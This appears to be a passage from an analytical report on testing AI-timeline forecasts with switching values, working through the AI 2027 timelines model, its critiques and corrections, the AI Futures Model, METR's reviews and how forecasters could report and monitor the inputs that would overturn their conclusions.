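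An uplift of 1.1x leaves the forecast unchanged, even though it is close to the switching value of 1.07x. A doubling time of 9.6 months overturns the forecast, but only by moving Automated Coder to late January 2030, which would hardly affect anyone's plans. When an input is this close to its switching value, it needs a closer look before an analyst reports a flip or a safe margin.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found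 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% short of 2, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x. If the uncertainty around METR's own estimate of 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) is roughly lognormal, the chance that the true figure is above 2x is about 40%. The point estimate can't settle whether to act as if the cutoff has been crossed, so that decision has to depend on the consequences of each error. A company that takes precautions a few months early loses some time and money, while one that takes them late may have missed the warning the threshold was meant to provide.

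## Checking whether the model's structure drives the conclusion

Every switching value so far came from changing a model's inputs while keeping its equations fixed. The 9.4-month switching value for Kokotajlo's doubling time, for example, holds only if the extra speed from AI grows exponentially. That is a structural assumption, meaning a choice about the model's form rather than the value of an input. If it is wrong, the conclusion can be false even when every input is right. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* is a good example because a critic publicly detailed its flaws and its developers published how far the corrections moved the date.

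### An input that could not change the answer

The AI Futures Project released the model in April 2025. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended the trend in AI's time horizon, which was then about 15 minutes. The forecasters' median doubling time was 4.5 months. They put 45% of the weight on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 10% on a curve that slows down, and the rest on plain exponential growth.

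In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique. One objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, even an endless series of doublings takes only

T × (1 + d + d² + …) = T / (1 − d)

With T at 4.5 and d at 0.9, this is 45 months, so AI's time horizon would become infinite in January 2029 regardless of its length in April 2025. The table shows how long it would take until AI can do tasks that take ten years of work, ignoring any help AI gives to research along the way.

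| Time horizon in April 2025 | Doublings needed | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 41 months | 100 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 months | 234 months |

With the start of 2030 as the cutoff, 57 months away, the starting time horizon has no switching value on the accelerating curve. But the formula must be wrong somewhere, because it puts an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks, which can do nothing at all, only eight months behind an AI that can write a small program. An analyst testing one input at a time would dismiss the starting horizon as unimportant and miss this error.

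A Reddit user set the starting point to 15 nanoseconds in the published code. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulations used the other curves, which do respond to the starting point. The fault showed only in the runs that used the accelerating curve, so the median alone would have hidden it.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which the project published in late 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. On this view, a weaker AI starts further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Moving back k doublings then adds 45 × (0.9^(−k) − 1) months to the wait, so the starting time horizon's switching value for the 2030 cutoff is about 80 seconds.

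That is a good defence of the curve but not of the code, which let users change the starting point without changing the doubling time. When no value of an input changes the conclusion, the analyst should be able to explain why. In the opening example, the chance of a chip shortage had no switching value because a shortage could add at most six months. There is no similar reason for a forecast to stay the same regardless of how capable AI is today.

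The model's other version had a similar problem. It began with the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and guessed that its ceiling was 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. This is true for ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, but if the ceiling is below 1.5, the curve never reaches 1.5. Their distribution gave this about a 2% chance. The ceiling also had little influence on the final forecast, because they set the date by hand after looking at the fitted curve.

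### Right inputs, wrong formula

A bigger error lay in how AI's help with research grew over time. The forecasters thought AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 8.5 times. For the points in between, the code took a geometric average of the two multipliers, which halfway gives

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average the extra speed, the multiplier minus one:

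1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, the values he intended, so varying those two inputs would not have exposed the mistake.

Running the model backward did expose the error. At a date as far in the past as the halfway point is in the future, the code gives a multiplier of 0.4, which would mean that AI had been cutting the speed of research by more than half. The intended formula gives 1.01. Using this kind of test, called a backcast, titotal showed that the model contradicted its authors' own estimates of past progress. The authors had not run a backcast before publishing.

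Correcting this bug alone moved the median date by nine months. The authors also made corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. All the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The effect on the conclusion depends on the cutoff date. The claim that a superhuman coder would more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027 no longer held. The claim that it would arrive before 2030 still held, by two months, and the main claim, that 2027 was a serious possibility, held easily.

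titotal thought that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The authors replied that people have to make these decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair reason to consult the model. Someone who had planned around the 55%, though, would have been relying on a formula nobody intended.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

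The project's next model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its authors say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. They also broke the change down. On Lifland's median inputs and the accelerating curve, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change | Approximate delay |
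|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches the milestone | 2 years |
| A shortage of computing power for experiments can hold research back | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

The first two rows are mostly changes of structure. The old model left out diminishing returns, so doubling the speed of research permanently doubled the pace of software improvement. In the new model, each improvement is harder to find than the last. Together, these two rows add about three years, moving the date from January 2027 to the start of 2030 before any other input changes. Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from AI improving more slowly than the forecasters expected.

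Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for errors they had not found. The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mostly to account for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the 2025 model. Its more complicated version gave December 2028, while his own median was 2030. Kokotajlo added one year, from 2029 to 2030. These adjustments are guesses, but they have some basis, because corrections to the previous model came to 27 months.

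### A structural assumption in the form of a number

The new model kept the accelerating curve and made its shape an input, the doubling difficulty growth factor that METR singled out. This factor plays the same role as d in the formula above. It is the ratio of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) needed for one doubling of the time horizon to that needed for the previous doubling. If the factor is 1, the time horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. It grows faster than that if the factor is below 1, and more slowly if the factor is above 1. Lifland's median for this factor was 0.92.

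When METR changed this input, the latest date it got for Automated Coder was 2049. A reader who set the input to 1 on the project's website got 2042, and a run at 0.99, reported in the comments on the December post, gave January 2040. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a value of 1 gave 2034.

This input also determines how much the website's other inputs matter. Suppose AI's time horizon is half an hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months, and effective compute grows at a constant rate. Kokotajlo thought at the time that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years, and Lifland thought it would need about 125 years.

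| Growth factor | Wait for 3-year tasks | Wait for 125-year tasks | Time horizon AI reaches in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 47 months | 55 months | nearly 7,000 years |
| 1 | 75 months | 104 months | about six months |
| 1.05 | 103 months | 167 months | about six weeks |

The last column is the switching value of the required time horizon for a cutoff five years away. With a growth factor of 0.92, Kokotajlo and Lifland can disagree about the requirement by a factor of 40 and still both expect an Automated Coder within five years. With a growth factor of 1, both expect it later, and the requirement would have to fall to about six months to change that. A switching value for the requirement therefore means little unless the analyst also gives the growth factor.

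The growth factor also has a switching value, which for the same five-year cutoff is about 0.965 with Kokotajlo's requirement and 0.933 with Lifland's. The second is very close to Lifland's median of 0.92, which rests on thin evidence. He guessed how much harder some doublings were than others, then worked out the growth factors his guesses implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. So his intuitions don't fit any single value, and 0.7 matched past data badly. He and his colleagues tried other curves but found none that was as simple and fitted better.

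Their main argument for a value below 1 is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argue that very long tasks require the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI with those skills should move quickly from one-year tasks to two-year tasks.

A commenter on the December post objected to the first argument on the grounds that time horizons might shoot up near the end because of how METR defines them, even if AI's underlying ability grows no faster and an Automated Coder needs just as much of it. Lifland answered that a very long time horizon is itself direct evidence that AI could replace human coders. The commenter is right that a steeper curve on this measure doesn't show that AI is improving faster, so anyone who changes the growth factor should also reconsider the required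 time horizon. Kokotajlo had the same doubt about his own 2034 result. In the table, raising the growth factor from 0.92 to 1 adds 49 months if the requirement stays at 125 years, but only 20 if it also drops to three years. The 2042 and 2049 dates may therefore overstate the delay for someone who changes both assumptions consistently.

### Three anchors in one model

New data then moved the forecast dates earlier again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project kept the model's structure but updated its inputs, after METR revised its time-horizon measurements and newer models continued the fast trend. Lifland's median for Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved about as far.

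In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that time horizons were a weak foundation. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people who disagree about the growth factor can get "vastly different predictions". The project therefore added coding uplift and company revenue to the trends, or anchors, that the forecasters use to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder will need. Each forecaster chose how to weight the anchors. The uplift anchor depends much less on the growth factor, because the forecasters expect the coding speedup to grow almost exponentially until shortly before the Automated Coder milestone.

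Kokotajlo's three anchors agreed closely, but he guessed the inputs to all of them, and their agreement doesn't test the whole structure of the model. The anchors set only the target, and a single set of equations determines the path to it, including the growth of computing power and the returns to research.

Agreement between the anchors is evidence about how much effective compute must grow, but almost none about how fast it will grow. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the three anchors require 1,000-fold, 2,000-fold and 4,000-fold growth. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the targets are 32, 36 and 39 months away. If growth slows to 6-fold a year, they are 46, 51 and 56 months away. The three dates still agree to within ten months, but all of them are more than a year later.

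METR's simplified model is a better test of the path, since it uses no time horizons and AI never automates all of the research in it. Kwa concluded from its median of 2032 that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The two models have different equations for automation, but Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, and computing power after 2030 grows at roughly the same rate in both. If that projection is wrong, both models are wrong.

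### Recomputing the conclusion under rival structures

An analyst can test structure in much the same way as inputs. The analyst keeps the base case, lists the modelling choices that informed critics dispute, changes one at a time and records whether the conclusion flips. Kokotajlo's forecast for Automated Coder in December 2025 gives a small example:

| Growth of time horizons | Automated Coder | Before 2030? | Before 2035? |
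|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling easier than the last | 2029 | Yes | Yes |
| Every doubling equally hard | 2034 | No | Yes |
| Every doubling equally hard, with a four-month doubling time | 2030 | No | Yes |

The claim about 2035 holds under all three, while the claim about 2030 depends on the accelerating curve. The last row shows why the inputs should change with the model's structure when the data require it. Someone who rejects acceleration has to explain the fast recent trend another way, such as by treating the four-month doubling time as permanent.

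Past data often don't determine which model structure is right. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the time-horizon data, with predictions for superhuman coders ranging from less than a year away to never. The project team liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

Forecasters who can't choose may give each structure a weight, and the weight then has a switching value of its own. Suppose 80% of the runs on an accelerating curve reach a milestone before the cutoff, but only 20% of the other runs do. If the accelerating curve has weight w, the overall chance is

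0.8w + 0.2 × (1 − w)

The chance reaches one half when w is 50%. At the 45% weight in the 2025 model, it would be 47% and the conclusion would narrowly fail. In this example, adding five percentage points to the weight would flip the conclusion. The authors later said they should have put more than 45% on the accelerating curve.

New evidence should change these weights as well as the inputs. The 1.7x speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November 2026 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They warned that their quick update might contain modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to change its main conclusions. They kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which can improve the inputs but can't change the weights, because all the simulations use the same equations.

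Suppose a rival structure had given that speed-up a 20% chance of happening so soon, while the most aggressive version of their model gave it less than 4%. The evidence would favour the rival by at least five to one, so a forecaster who had thought the two structures equally likely should move most of the weight to the rival before recalculating any switching values.

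## Reporting how far an input must move

A forecast described as "robust to reasonable changes in the inputs" might survive a near-doubling of its most important input, or a 5% error in that input might overturn it. Readers can't tell which, and they can't check whether their own estimate of an input counts as reasonable. Switching values let them do both, as long as the analyst also reports what those values depend on.

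### A sample report

For Kokotajlo's August forecast, two tables and a short paragraph are enough. One table covers the inputs:

| Input | Base case | The conclusion fails if the input is | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the extra speed | 5 months | above 9.4 months | 2 to 6.9 months from surveys and code output; 20 months from survey respondents' guesses about the coming year |
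| Uplift now | 2x | below 1.07x | 1.04x (new recruits in METR's trial) to 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) |
| Uplift needed | 20x | above 257x | 20x to 32x (simple and full models of the AI Futures Project) |

The other records everything that a reader needs to interpret those numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion and cutoff | An Automated Coder arrives before 1 January 2030, if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
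| Base-case result | Mid-2028, nearly 19 months before the cutoff |
| Other inputs | Fixed at their base-case values, with no random sampling |
| Smallest joint change | About 1.4x and 7.2 months, if a fourfold error in the extra speed is as likely as a 1.5-fold error in the doubling time |
| Inputs that never flip it | Uplift needed, anywhere in its published range |
| Rival structures | Fails if each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last, or if the extra speed grows in a straight line |
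| Model and date | Three-input uplift model with Kokotajlo's medians, August 2026; months counted from 1 September 2026 |

The row on rival structures requires two extra calculations. If each doubling takes 40% longer than the one before, the first four take 5 × (1 + 1.4 + 1.96 + 2.74) = 35.5 months. The remaining quarter of a doubling takes nearly five more months, which uses up the 40 months. If the extra speed instead rises by 1 every five months, as it does during the first doubling, it needs 90 months to go from 1 to 19, and Automated Coder arrives in March 2034.

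The date matters because switching values become outdated even when nobody changes an input. By 1 December 2026, 37 months remained before the cutoff, so anyone who still estimated current uplift at 2x would get a switching value of 8.7 months for the doubling time, not 9.4.

An analyst should also keep in the table any estimates that lie beyond the switching values, here the published figures of 1.04x and 20 months. A note under the table can explain why they get little weight.

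Many readers will skip the tables, so the conclusion needs a few sentences of its own:

With Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Those inputs include AI making engineers twice as fast now, and that extra speed doubling every 5 months. The Automated Coder would arrive after the start of 2030 if AI now made engineers less than 7% faster, or if the extra speed took more than 9.4 months to double. Smaller changes to both inputs, to 1.4 times as fast and a doubling time of 7.2 months, would together have the same effect. The forecast also assumes that the extra speed keeps growing exponentially, and linear growth would delay the Automated Coder to 2034.

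### Cutoffs that flatter a conclusion

An analyst can make almost any forecast look safe by moving the cutoff. With the same inputs, the doubling time could rise by 88% before Automated Coder would arrive after the start of 2030, and it could triple before Automated Coder would arrive after the start of 2032. But a rise of only 4% would delay it past July 2028. A supporter could report the 2032 figure and call the forecast robust, while a critic could report the July 2028 figure and call it fragile, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

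The choice of statistic allows the same freedom. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the conclusion "more likely than not by 2030" holds by a wide margin, but "90% likely by 2030" is already false.

Kwa's claim about 2036 shows how much the choice of cutoff matters in published work. A difficulty exponent of 0.9 moves his median only to 2034, so that input seems not to threaten his conclusion. If the cutoff were the start of 2034, the same exponent would overturn the conclusion on its own. Nothing suggests that Kwa chose 2036 to make the conclusion look more robust, but no decision depends on that year, so readers cannot judge whether it is the right cutoff.

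The best protection is to take the cutoff from a decision and write it down before running the model. If there is no particular decision, the analyst can also give switching values for a cutoff on either side, which takes one extra column.

### What forecasters and governments report now

HM Treasury tells British officials to include switching values when they present their results, but its template for the summary table has no column for them. Its worked example gives a net value and a margin of error for each of five options for cleaning up coastal pollution. The recommended option, a bigger clean-up team, is worth £55 million, give or take £5 million. The analysts reject a total ban on the pollutant because it is worth less, at £45 million. Readers have to work out for themselves that the clean-up team's value would have to fall by £10 million, twice its margin of error, to equal the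 ban's.

American guidance puts more weight on how much each input moves the result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis* recommends varying one factor at a time between two set amounts, such as a minimum and a maximum, and documenting which factors affect the cost most. This shows where an estimate is most sensitive, but it reveals a change in the conclusion only if one of the two amounts lies past the switching value. Forecasters could usefully copy GAO's practice of documenting ranges during data collection, before estimators know which values would change the conclusion.

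No rule requires AI forecasters to report any of this, and their formats vary. In METR's February note, Kwa gives a switching value for slowness, states its direction, and adds the efficiency gain it implies, which is easier to picture. However, his range for slowness is in a list much earlier in the note, so a reader could easily miss that the switching value lies inside it. The note also describes the conclusions of the AI Futures Model as "fairly robust to simplifications", without specifying which conclusions or how far they moved. A single sentence could replace both statements: "The median reaches 2036 if slowness exceeds 3.6, which is inside our range of 1.5 to 4.2, with the other inputs drawn at random."

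The AI Futures Project publishes its model on a website where visitors can change the inputs and see how the forecast date moves. Its August post gives the forecasters' medians and much of the evidence for them but lists no switching values, so readers have to find those values by trial and error. Unlike a printed table, the website lets a reader who rejects four of the inputs change all four at once. In the three-input version, each switching value takes one line of algebra, so the page could also show all three next to the inputs.

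Jones's paper on spending to reduce AI risk gives a formula for when spending nothing is best. Readers can enter their own values for all the inputs at once. They can also check the formula, which reveals the mismatch between ten years of spending and one year of cost. If Jones had reported only how often his simulations favoured spending nothing, readers would have had to rebuild the model to find the error.

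### The April 2026 review of AGI forecasting

Readers who can't rebuild a model depend on someone else having tested it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND, an American research institute, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026). They found few independent models that use trends in computing power to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They also found that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test how sensitive the models are to other assumptions. Partly for that reason, they rate predictions of specific dates as weak evidence.

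This is somewhat out of date. The review's sources for the shortage of models are from 2020 and 2021. Since then, titotal and Peter Johnson have found errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model, and Kwa has built a simpler alternative to its successor. But these were individual efforts, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on his, so "not systematically" is still a fair description. The review synthesizes published work, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked.

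Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists fund independent replications, with sensitivity analysis of the main inputs, and competing models with different structures. They also want "red teams" to build scenarios in which a leading forecast breaks down, and a common record of the values that each model uses. A red team's scenario is in effect a flipping point found by deliberate search. The common record would let an analyst check whether one model's estimate of an input lies past another model's switching value without searching through appendices and spreadsheets, as analysts must do now.

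### Watching the inputs after publication

A switching value is most useful after publication if someone has named the measurement that would show an input approaching it. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for revisiting plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Kwa's July estimate for Anthropic implies AI had already passed that mark, while lower estimates from the same months imply it had not. The trigger didn't specify how to measure this, so whether AI had passed it depended on which measurement a reader trusted.

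For the uplift forecast, the obvious thing to track is the uplift itself. If it was 2x on 1 September 2026, each possible doubling time predicts a different figure on later dates:

| Date of measurement | Base case (doubling every 5 months) | Automated Coder in January 2029 (every 6.6 months) | Automated Coder in January 2030 (every 9.4 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 3.3x | 2.9x | 2.6x |
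| 1 September 2027 | 6.3x | 4.5x | 3.4x |
| 1 March 2028 | 13x | 7.6x | 4.8x |

If uplift is below 3.4x in September 2027, the doubling time has been longer than 9.4 months, and the conclusion about 2030 is in doubt.

The later measurement has to use the same method as the starting one. Kwa's method, which takes the square root of the increase in merged code, gave 2.8x for the second quarter of 2026, compared with Kokotajlo's 2x. Checking a later figure from Kwa's method against 3.4x would make the forecast look safer than it is. If his method always overstates the extra speed by the same factor, its warning level for the third quarter of 2027 is about 6.5x. Reaching that level would take a 42-fold increase in merged code, compared with the eightfold increase behind the 2.8x figure. An increase that large might reflect how much code AI produces more than how fast research is going, so an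 analyst would also want a second measurement. METR could supply one by repeating its fixed research task with each new model.

The AI Futures Project also compares its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with events. In August, it estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Both dates imply that the milestone comes about 20 months into the scenario, which began in April 2025. The start of 2030 is 57 months after that, so the pace would have to average about 35% for the milestone to arrive that late. The post doesn't include this figure, but it would give the regular comparison a clear warning level.

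The next measurement has to come late enough to be informative and early enough to act on. Suppose a company can measure the extra speed to within a factor of 1.5. In March 2027, it couldn't distinguish 3.3x from 2.9x. By September, it could just about distinguish 6.3x from 4.5x. By March 2028, the difference would be obvious, but a company with a data centre due in January 2029 might have no time to change its plans.

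Fixed calendar dates also work badly for reviewing a fast-changing forecast. In April, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecast every quarter, but other work delayed the next update until mid-August. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to tie reviews to the current doubling time. In its model of self-accelerating progress, discoveries arrive at random, and uncertainty about the time left before runaway progress shrinks only in proportion to that time. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, smooth progress would run away after about 17 months, but progress in large steps would have a 14% to 20% chance of doing so within a year. These numbers are illustrative rather than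 forecasts. For the uplift forecast, tying reviews to the doubling time would mean a review every five months at first, and every three months if the doubling time fell to three.

Finally, the report should state in advance what would change. Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because people dispute what a milestone means once AI has passed it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A trigger can instead oblige someone to reconsider one named decision. The company with the data centre could commit to review its schedule in September 2027, and to pay for faster construction if the uplift is above 4.5x unless the review finds a specific fault in the measurement. HM Treasury similarly tells officials to have an evaluation plan ready before they submit a proposal, and to include the cost of monitoring in the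 appraisal. The commitment matters most when the result is close, because a manager who has signed a cheap, slow building contract has a reason to find fault with a reading of 4.6x.
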